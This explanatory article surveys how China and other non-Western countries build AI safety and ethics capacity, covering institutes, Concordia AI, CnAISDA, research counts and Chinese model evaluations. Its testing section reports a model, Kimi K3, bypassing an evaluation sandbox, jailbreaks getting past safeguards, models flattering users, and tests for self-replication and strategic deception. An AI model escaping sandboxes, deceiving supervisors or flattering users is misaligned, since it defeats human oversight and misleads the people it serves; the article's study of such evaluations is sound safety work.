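# Building AI safety research and ethics capacity in China and other non-Western countries

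## What is safety and ethics capacity, and why does it matter outside the West?

AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of control. Governments began to treat it as a separate policy field in 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada then set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI for risks.

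A country's AI safety capacity is the people, institutions, money, access to models, computing power and authority it needs to do safety work and act on the results. Few countries have much of it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from every region, concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

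Helping other countries build safety capacity is one of two main strategies for reducing risk from AI built abroad. It is meant to make the people who build and use AI models there better at finding and stopping dangerous ones. The other strategy is compute controls. Governments limit a rival's access to advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or rented computing power, mainly through export rules, to weaken or delay its models.

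### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Work on preventing severe harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of control | Measuring whether a chatbot would help a novice to make a nerve agent |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend | Training a coding assistant to repair a failing program instead of deleting the test that exposes the fault |
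| AI ethics | Moral reasoning about how people should build and use AI | Asking whether a hospital may let a model decide who gets an intensive-care bed |
| Frontier model | A general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time | Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify | R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 |
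| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves | Giving a model 100 computer-security puzzles and counting how many it solves unaided |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | A system copies itself to outside servers, and nobody can find every copy |

Researchers in different places define "safety" differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, and uses "security" for resistance to interference such as cyberattacks. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition that includes socioeconomic harms, such as job losses, and AI's environmental harms. An economist in Accra who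 studies automation is a safety researcher under the broad definition but not the narrow one, so any headcount of the field in Africa depends on the definition used.

Alignment raises the ethical question of whose intentions and values an AI system should follow. Bengio and colleagues note that these may belong to developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, and that they can conflict. Somebody has to choose among them, and engineering alone doesn't settle the choice. The closest thing to a common text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted in 2021 and later supplemented with a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it. Ethics capacity is a country's ability to reason about these choices itself. It requires philosophers, lawyers or religious scholars who understand how models work, and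 some setting in which developers have to answer them.

### Six parts of safety capacity

Trained people are the scarcest part of this capacity in most places, and a country that pays for a researcher's doctorate can lose the benefit when that researcher joins a company abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers migrate abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share.

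Institutions keep such people working together after a grant runs out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules and public bodies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Eleven have a safety institute or equivalent. Most of the other bodies that deal with AI are older ministries and regulators that took on the subject.

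*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts the average budget of the new AI governance institutes at about $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). The comparison is crude because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it gives a sense of how many products a single institute could examine.

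Access to models means being able to examine a system early and closely enough to test it. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some of the more promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, need more access than companies usually give. Open-weight models give this access to anyone with the hardware, though often only after release. Access can also disappear. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended all use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Full access returned on 1 July. A foreign institute halfway through testing either model would have lost access for weeks.

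Computing power is the most concentrated of the six. According to the United Nations panel, 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15 per cent was in China and 10 per cent was everywhere else. Evaluation needs only a small fraction of the computing power that training needs, but the better tests now let a model act inside a simulated environment, and these cost more to build than a list of questions.

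The last component is the authority to act on findings by delaying a release, demanding a change or forbidding a use. Other accounts of AI capacity tend to include this authority in a broader category. The United Nations panel divides capacity into infrastructure, talent and governance, while Cai and Guan have five pillars (infrastructure, research, capital, skills, and institutions with their regulations). Both schemes work well enough for describing what a country needs to take part in AI generally. They are less suited to safety because they don't separate discovering that a model is dangerous from acting on that discovery, and a state can be good at the first with no means of doing the second.

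Suppose a country of 60 million people has done nearly everything right. Its safety institute has forty researchers, a secure five-year budget and access to a national computing cluster for its tests. The country's one large developer gives the institute each new model a month before release. In the third week of testing, the researchers find that the latest model will guide someone with a little knowledge of biology through growing a dangerous pathogen, and that a few hours of further training remove its remaining refusals. They send the developer a detailed warning. The developer, which has promised investors an open-weight release on Friday, disputes how serious the risk is and releases the model anyway.

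The country has five of the six parts of this capacity, but nobody has the authority to act in time. The institute's founding decree only allows it to study and advise. The health ministry can act against a product only after it has hurt somebody, and this one has not yet done so. By Sunday thousands of people have copies, and a law that parliament passes the following month cannot recall them.

Schwab and colleagues found much the same arrangement in reality, with no safety or evaluation institute in their twenty jurisdictions holding enforcement powers. Richer states share this weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-known bodies of its kind, cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a deployment, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. The June 2026 suspension shows that a government can halt access to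 a frontier model within its reach, although in that case the government published neither the directive nor its legal basis.

Statutes are an imperfect measure of a government's authority. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may have more power over developers than its statutes suggest. Authority also mostly stops at the border. If the developer in the invented case had been foreign, a strong statute could have kept the model out of local products and public services, but not kept its weights off the internet.

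### What "non-Western" covers

"Non-Western" is a loose label that usually covers China, the rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Japan and Kenya share little beyond the label. Japan is a rich G7 member with its own AI safety institute, while Kenya's main AI bill is still in committee and the post of commissioner, who would enforce it, does not yet exist. Many people in Argentina or Brazil would call their countries Western.

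The alternatives have their own troubles. Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities. That definition leaves Japan out, and they have to treat China as an exception when they describe where computing power and expertise lie. Cai and Guan, who write from Fudan University in Shanghai, prefer "Global South" but deny that it is a bloc. They sort its members into four types by what each can do and what it wants:

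- most African Union states, which put development first
- the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN, which balance competing sets of rules
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which seek technological and regulatory autonomy
- small island states, which work mainly through regional and international organisations

For safety work, the division between countries that build frontier models and countries that don't may matter more than any of these. Schwab and colleagues group Britain, France and Canada with Kenya, Nigeria and India as countries that don't. All of them have to govern models made elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. China is the only non-Western country that builds frontier models, so its needs are different. The developers are within its jurisdiction, and Chinese safety researchers could therefore, in principle, influence a model before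 its release.

### The case for building it

The argument from China's capabilities rests on that possibility. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap, while in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Both reports are consistent with Epoch AI's range. If that range holds, an ability that alarms testers in San Francisco will probably appear in a Chinese model within about a year, whatever Western companies do about their own models.

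Local safety capacity matters even more in China because several leading developers there publish their models' weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026. After release, the developer's ability to prevent misuse is "almost none", according to the United Nations panel, because anyone can retrain the model and the developer cannot see who is running it. The useful safety work therefore has to happen before release, inside the company or in an institution that the company listens to. Foreign researchers can test a published Chinese model thoroughly, but only after the developer has decided to release it.

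Another argument is that most of the world's population lives outside the West, but the methods for checking AI were developed elsewhere. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) says that assurance, which means assessing whether a system deserves trust and telling others the result, developed mainly in advanced economies and leaves many risks in developing countries unaddressed. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages. A tester in London might never think to test for it. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* cites the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a parallel case of imported technology that ignored local risks. The parallel is only partial, because the fall of Ferdinand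 Marcos and the Chernobyl accident, both in 1986, also contributed to the decision to leave the plant idle.

How much this argument supports frontier safety work over other kinds of oversight is open to dispute. Adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio and colleagues, so for now fewer people there use the leading models directly. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* raises a stronger objection, that the new institutes look for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference, while the systems that already allocate welfare or score children's risk in the Global South go almost unexamined. On that view, a government in Lima or Nairobi with money for twenty specialists should put them on the welfare software first. The reply is that a frontier model can harm people who never use it, for instance through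 a cyberattack on a power grid. The United Nations panel also judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to absorb the damage. Both points seem right, but the two kinds of work need the same few specialists, and how a government assigns them will depend on whether it defines safety widely or narrowly.

The remaining argument is about trust. A government that doubts an outsider's motives has little reason to act on the outsider's evaluation. Segun and colleagues call for an African institute partly because foreign powers have long undermined African sovereignty, and they see today's technology companies as part of that history. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán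 Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, makes a related argument against compute controls. It holds that export controls and technological blockades weaken countries' ability and willingness to join in global safety work. If so, compute controls and capacity building partly work against each other.

The evidence for the trust argument is thinner than for the others. It is mostly history and stated positions, and the World Internet Conference has an obvious stake in the matter. A documented case of a government rejecting a sound foreign safety finding because of who produced it would be stronger evidence. There is also some evidence that shared work can be accepted across borders. China, India, Japan and Kenya all nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. Those experts gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, a much smaller commitment than agreeing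 to hold back a model because another country says it is unsafe. Even this limited role required each government to have someone qualified to nominate.

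## How did an AI safety research community form in China?

Chinese scientists wrote about machines more capable than people well before any Chinese company could hope to build one. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an essay on the "superbrain", a machine intelligence that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang and two other senior researchers, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one, because machines have better hardware than the brain, can run without rest, can cooperate at any scale and might improve themselves repeatedly. He expected the world to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake people. He was hopeful and thought humanity might merge with its successor, but acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

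Huang went on to lead the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory founded in 2018. He and Gao Wen both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. In 2021 they and five co-authors published an article on technical countermeasures to the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. They summarised approaches to alignment from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that people cannot control. They also said the subject had received little attention in China.

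The article is better evidence that its authors had read the Western literature than that they had a research programme. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that "consciousness" seems to mean a human-like ability to learn quickly in one passage and a tendency to evade control in another. The authors propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give a machine human values, but a paragraph later they judge this extremely difficult and conclude that only a working copy of a human brain in software would do it. BAAI itself has not become a major producer of safety research.

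Other safety concerns in China drew less on Bostrom. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, had long complained that machine learning lacked robustness, controllability and explainability. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while they were still rudimentary. (Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some incentive to stress the problem.) Many Chinese safety researchers of the early 2020s worked on faults of this kind rather than on how to specify a system's goals.

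### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan) has done more than any other organisation to connect these researchers with each other and with colleagues abroad. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse is its chief executive. By 2022, under the name Concordia Consulting, it had translated some alignment texts into Chinese and run what it called China's first lecture series on alignment, with speakers such as Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano.

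Concordia then became the main group documenting the field. Tse shared the first edition of its report on AI safety in China with other guests at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and a colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, joined the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*. Concordia now also tests models, and its public risk monitor, available in Chinese and English, covers 47 of them, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

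Most of the statistics on Chinese safety research come from Concordia, which exists partly to make that research grow. This is a problem for anyone studying the field, but Concordia publishes its criteria and its list of papers, so outsiders can check them.

### From signatures to an institution

In 2023 Chinese scientists began signing international warnings about AI. Huang signed the open letter asking developers to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months. In May leading Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October several of China's best-known AI scientists signed another letter, in Oxford, calling for coordinated action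 on safety research and governance.

Signing a letter requires little commitment, and some of the signatories may mainly have wanted to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. It is less plausible that they were expressing concern just to impress foreigners, because much of what Huang, Zhang and others have said about these risks was in Chinese, to Chinese audiences at events in China, and nobody promoted it abroad.

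The Bletchley summit brought the Chinese government into AI safety discussions. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy at home. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session about keeping AI under human control, and China signed the declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their safety institutes. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, the new institutes gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts a model to copy and a reason to hurry, since the institutes were starting to talk to one another.

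At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. The decision didn't specify which risks the system would address, and because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, readers could take the goal to cover anything from political content to loss of control. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

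Several groups then tried to become the national institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement before the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

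### Who founded CnAISDA, and why it is a network

CnAISDA has no single founder. Singer and colleagues identify four people who were prominent in building it:

- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, who has said publicly that humanity will be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI
- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar and adviser to the State Council, who chaired the body that in 2021 issued ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control
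- Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, who announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article
- Zeng Yi, who also directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing

CnAISDA's members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support or to advocate for industrial development. Tsinghua is the centre, since CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are there.

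Singer and colleagues offer several reasons why CnAISDA was set up as a network. The government did not have to choose among rival bidders. There were precedents in Canada, France and India, which had divided the work of a safety institute among existing organisations. A network was also enough for what seems to be CnAISDA's main job, representing China in conversations with foreign institutes. A domestic agency that tested models might have led to binding requirements on Chinese developers when the leadership wanted them to grow quickly. These are inferences from the association's structure and from interviews, and even CnAISDA's relationship with the government is unclear. Fu has said only that the association began "with government support".

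In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain had given its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Of the six parts of safety capacity, CnAISDA therefore added an institution and greater standing for people who already had some, but no new money, computing power, access to models or authority. Several of its members test models, as they did before it existed.

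Academics' standing may matter more than that suggests, because they are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think that the group behind CnAISDA may have influenced this language, and that the Party backed CnAISDA largely to gain a seat in international discussions.

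### Counting the papers

Concordia's counts of "frontier AI safety" papers are the main measure of how far research has grown.

| Period | Papers a month | Edition of Concordia's report |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | 2024 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 2024 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | 2026 |
| April 2026 | 57 | 2026 |

The earlier figures are from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. The later figures are from that edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The 2026 edition also identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

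For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, keeping only those about large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. It sorted them into alignment, robustness, monitoring (which covers evaluation and interpretability) and "systemic safety", which covers wider problems such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse. Alignment was the largest category, and few papers were about interpretability. To find the key research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers. A group qualified if one of its members appeared there on at least three papers.

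The growth is large enough that some of it must be real, but the figures are not directly comparable. The first two are averages and the last two are single months, and conference deadlines make monthly output uneven. Because Concordia excludes work on small models, the count can also rise without anyone new entering the field. A laboratory that switched from fooling image classifiers in 2022 to fooling chatbots now would enter the count with the same staff and much the same methods. The number of groups fell from 13 to 11 between the 2023 and 2024 editions, while output was rising, because Concordia had tightened its criteria for inclusion.

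A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. Concordia tried to assess quality by checking whether each group's senior safety authors had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a leading conference, or ranked among the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had at least one such author. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging. They reflect a researcher's past work, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

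A count of safety papers gives equal weight to work that may differ greatly in value. One paper by ByteDance's responsible AI team, on making a language model forget unwanted material, appeared on the Center for AI Safety's list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. SafeWork-R1, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, belongs to a line of research that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presents as a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, its method does not obviously differ from the standard way of training a frontier model. Judging such work requires reading it, and the most useful evidence would be a list of the results that developers had adopted.

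These figures also can't be used to calculate China's share of the world's safety research, because Concordia counts only Chinese papers. The most widely circulated bibliometric figures cover AI as a whole. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), a news item on Stanford University's AI Index, reports that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Safety research may not follow the same pattern, since a country can be strong in computer vision or robotics and still do little work on loss of control. A fair comparison would apply Concordia's criteria to American, British and other papers from the same months.

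### The dispute over how to build a field

In 2023 a writer in China started an argument on an English-language forum by claiming that China had no AI safety field. Chinese adherents of effective altruism, a mostly Western movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had spent more than five years trying to build one. The writer looked through their forums and found mainly expatriates and people living abroad, who posted in English and repeated Western ideas. Concordia was the only significant safety group, and it worked only on field-building. Only one group did technical alignment research, and its founder paid all its costs personally. The writer predicted that five more years of the same approach would change nothing.

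The writer's explanation was cultural. Chinese colleagues found the movement around AI safety strange, but not safety itself. In this account, many Chinese people consider it childish to choose a career in order to change the world, and see volunteering as a sign that one's labour is worth little. When the writer raised the risks of AI at work, colleagues found them interesting and said they might switch jobs if a company paid well for such work. The writer therefore proposed that somebody hire Chinese researchers to work on, for example, interpretability for $50,000 to $100,000 a year, a high salary for a new PhD. The writer expected the prestige of these posts to attract more researchers, which speeches would not do.

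One reader complained that the post made empirical claims with almost no sources. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young people who cared about altruism. This reader's interview on AI safety with a Chinese magazine had drawn over 100,000 views and only favourable comments. The post's writer had begged people never to translate a Harry Potter novel popular among Western AI-safety enthusiasts, but someone pointed out that a Chinese translation already existed and had good reviews. Other readers discussed strategy. One argued that many senior Chinese leaders are engineers and would listen to a technical case. Another expected leaders and intellectuals to pick up the subject from the Western press once the West took it seriously.

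The prediction failed. Concordia has since counted about six Chinese AI safety papers a month in the year the writer saw only one technical group, and 57 a month three years later. Part of the gap in 2023 came from different definitions, because the writer was looking for alignment research and Concordia also counts robustness, watermarking and much else. Even so, 28 research groups can reasonably be called a field.

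The writer was more accurate about where a field would develop. It grew in universities and state-backed laboratories, where a safety paper earns the same credit as any other, and the founders of CnAISDA already had high standing at home. Effective altruist forums played little visible part. But the well-paid jobs have been slow to come. According to EconoTimes's summary of his October 2026 essay, Nick Corvino finds few established full-time roles for independent safety researchers and "basically no money" to support them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. So nobody has yet tried the writer's remedy on a large scale, and the number of papers grew without it.

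The critics can point out that Bletchley and the foreign institutes came first and a Chinese counterpart followed, which broadly fits the reply about the Western press. Concordia's part is harder to assess. It was translating, organizing meetings and giving briefings while the field grew, but in the same years Chinese companies began to release powerful language models, which gave every computer science department a reason to study them. The record doesn't show how much of the growth came from each.

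The argument returned in 2026, when several new projects set out to translate safety and rationalist writing into Chinese. In *On Social Reality in China* (2026), the Chinese-American blogger alkjash welcomed them but warned of obstacles such as the force of shame and a deep cynicism about other people's motives. The blogger left China at four and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes". However, reporting from Beijing also suggests there are obstacles. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find warnings of doom remote and distinctly Western, and trust the state to shut down a dangerous system.

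In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) draws a lesson from climate policy, where Chinese officials came to believe in the problem for themselves. On this view, AI safety will advance in China once policymakers see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. There was some sign of this in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

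## Who tests advanced AI models in China, and what have they found?

In China, several organisations rather than a single body test advanced AI models before release, and some of them belong to the CnAISDA network. Paul Triolo writes in Asia Society's report on the 2026 World AI Conference that researchers in Shanghai build much of the technical tooling for these tests, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how the results should inform rules.

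| Body | What it is | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that also trains its own models | Runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models), and AI45, a safety research programme |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | The city's safety institute, under Zeng Yi | Built ForesightSafety Bench, which covers risks from agents, robots and AI used in science |
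| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Develops international evaluation standards and scales for grading safety capability |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs the AI Safety Benchmark and certifies companies that take part |
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards | Writes AI safety standards and a general framework of risks |
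| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Publishes a risk monitor that compares models over time |

Some people appear in more than one row of the table. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, his deputies come from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for testing information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. A few days later, TC260 published more immediate priorities, which included agents, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, but not loss of control as a separate subject.

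### How Shanghai AI Laboratory rates a model

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a framework for frontier risks in 2025, and the laboratory has since used it to rate models. The researchers first describe how a harm would come about, specifying the setting in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. For self-replication, the setting might be a company that lets a model manage its servers. The threat would come from the model itself, and the capability would be copying its own weights to another machine and running them there.

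The researchers then test models on tasks that require the capability and compare the results with two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the framework defines as intolerable. If a model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

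In July 2025 the laboratory published its first results, which covered seven risks. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model develops AI without supervision. Most models were green on self-replication and strategic deception, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were yellow. Most models were yellow on persuasion because they influenced people effectively.

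The researchers couldn't rule out that most models were also yellow on biological and chemical risks, and said firmer claims would need a more detailed study of the threats. This is the least reassuring result, because a threshold is not much use if testers can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), covers five risks, leaving out biology, chemistry and collusion between models. Its tests are harder than before, with more complex cyber scenarios, a test in which one model tries to persuade another, and a limit on the computing resources available to the model in the self-replication test. The researchers also study agents that extend their own memory and tools as they work, since these changes may make a safe agent unsafe. The laboratory says it made the update because AI is changing quickly, and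 that its work follows the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph.

Even so, ratings like these go out of date quickly. The laboratory's green and yellow ratings describe models earlier than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026, Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox (a sealed test environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

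### CAICT's tests of fifteen coding models

CAICT's tests are closer to an industrial certification scheme. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, tests the models they register, and gives participating companies certificates. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes the scheme in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. He had earlier judged CAICT's evaluation the most regularly updated of three Chinese evaluations he reviewed.

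In July 2025 CAICT released results on the safety and security of 15 coding models. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's risk class | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were therefore rated medium or high risk. This is a poor result for tools that write software for other people, but it is hard to act on because CAICT anonymises most of its results. A bank choosing a coding assistant may be unable to tell whether the model it is considering was one of the two rated high risk. The ratings also don't directly measure the risk of loss of control. They assess models as coding tools, and a model could do badly in these tests without showing any tendency to deceive its users or resist being shut down.

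Ding also translated other CAICT findings. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to induce it. The starting rate is not given, so this could mean a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent.

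CAICT had previously tested for harmful content, resistance to attacks and safe applications. The benchmark's second version, from February 2026, adds deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for particular industries and for agents. In the first results of 2026, agents that run on a phone or other device rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One plausible explanation is that Chinese developers have had years of practice in meeting content rules and much less in controlling what a model does with a user's files and accounts.

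CAICT had not published comparable results for deception or loss of control when AI Safety in China reviewed the new version in the spring. The test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and according to the newsletter, it was unclear when the rest would follow.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark written mostly by researchers at Zeng's institute or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers more of these risks. A blog summary, intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), gives some of the results, mostly for American models. Llama-4-Maverick almost never complied with direct harmful requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude models withstood the jailbreaks, but they often failed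 the tests of agents' autonomy and nearly always flattered the user. The summary is unofficial, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between direct requests and jailbreaks is a good reason to distrust any safety score based on direct requests alone.

### What Concordia's monitor shows

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the same four risks over time: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Most of the other bodies publish a result and move on to the next batch of models. Concordia's platform gives each model a risk index that rises with the model's dangerous capabilities and falls as its safeguards improve. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore score lower than a weaker model with poor ones.

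*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first results, reported record highs for models released over the previous year.

| Risk | Rise in the highest index over a year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures track the worst model to date, not the average one, so a single careless developer could produce the whole increase. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. The Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in risk, then improved on some risks. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a developer can reduce a model's risk while making it more capable.

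The monitor's results for the first quarter of 2026 differed more sharply by type of risk. In May, Concordia reported in AI Safety in China that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This makes sense because a developer can collect thousands of requests for help with a nerve agent, train the model to refuse them and count the refusals. It is much harder to list every way an agent might mislead its supervisor during a long task. Developers also get no outside complaints about a model that could mislead its supervisor but never has.

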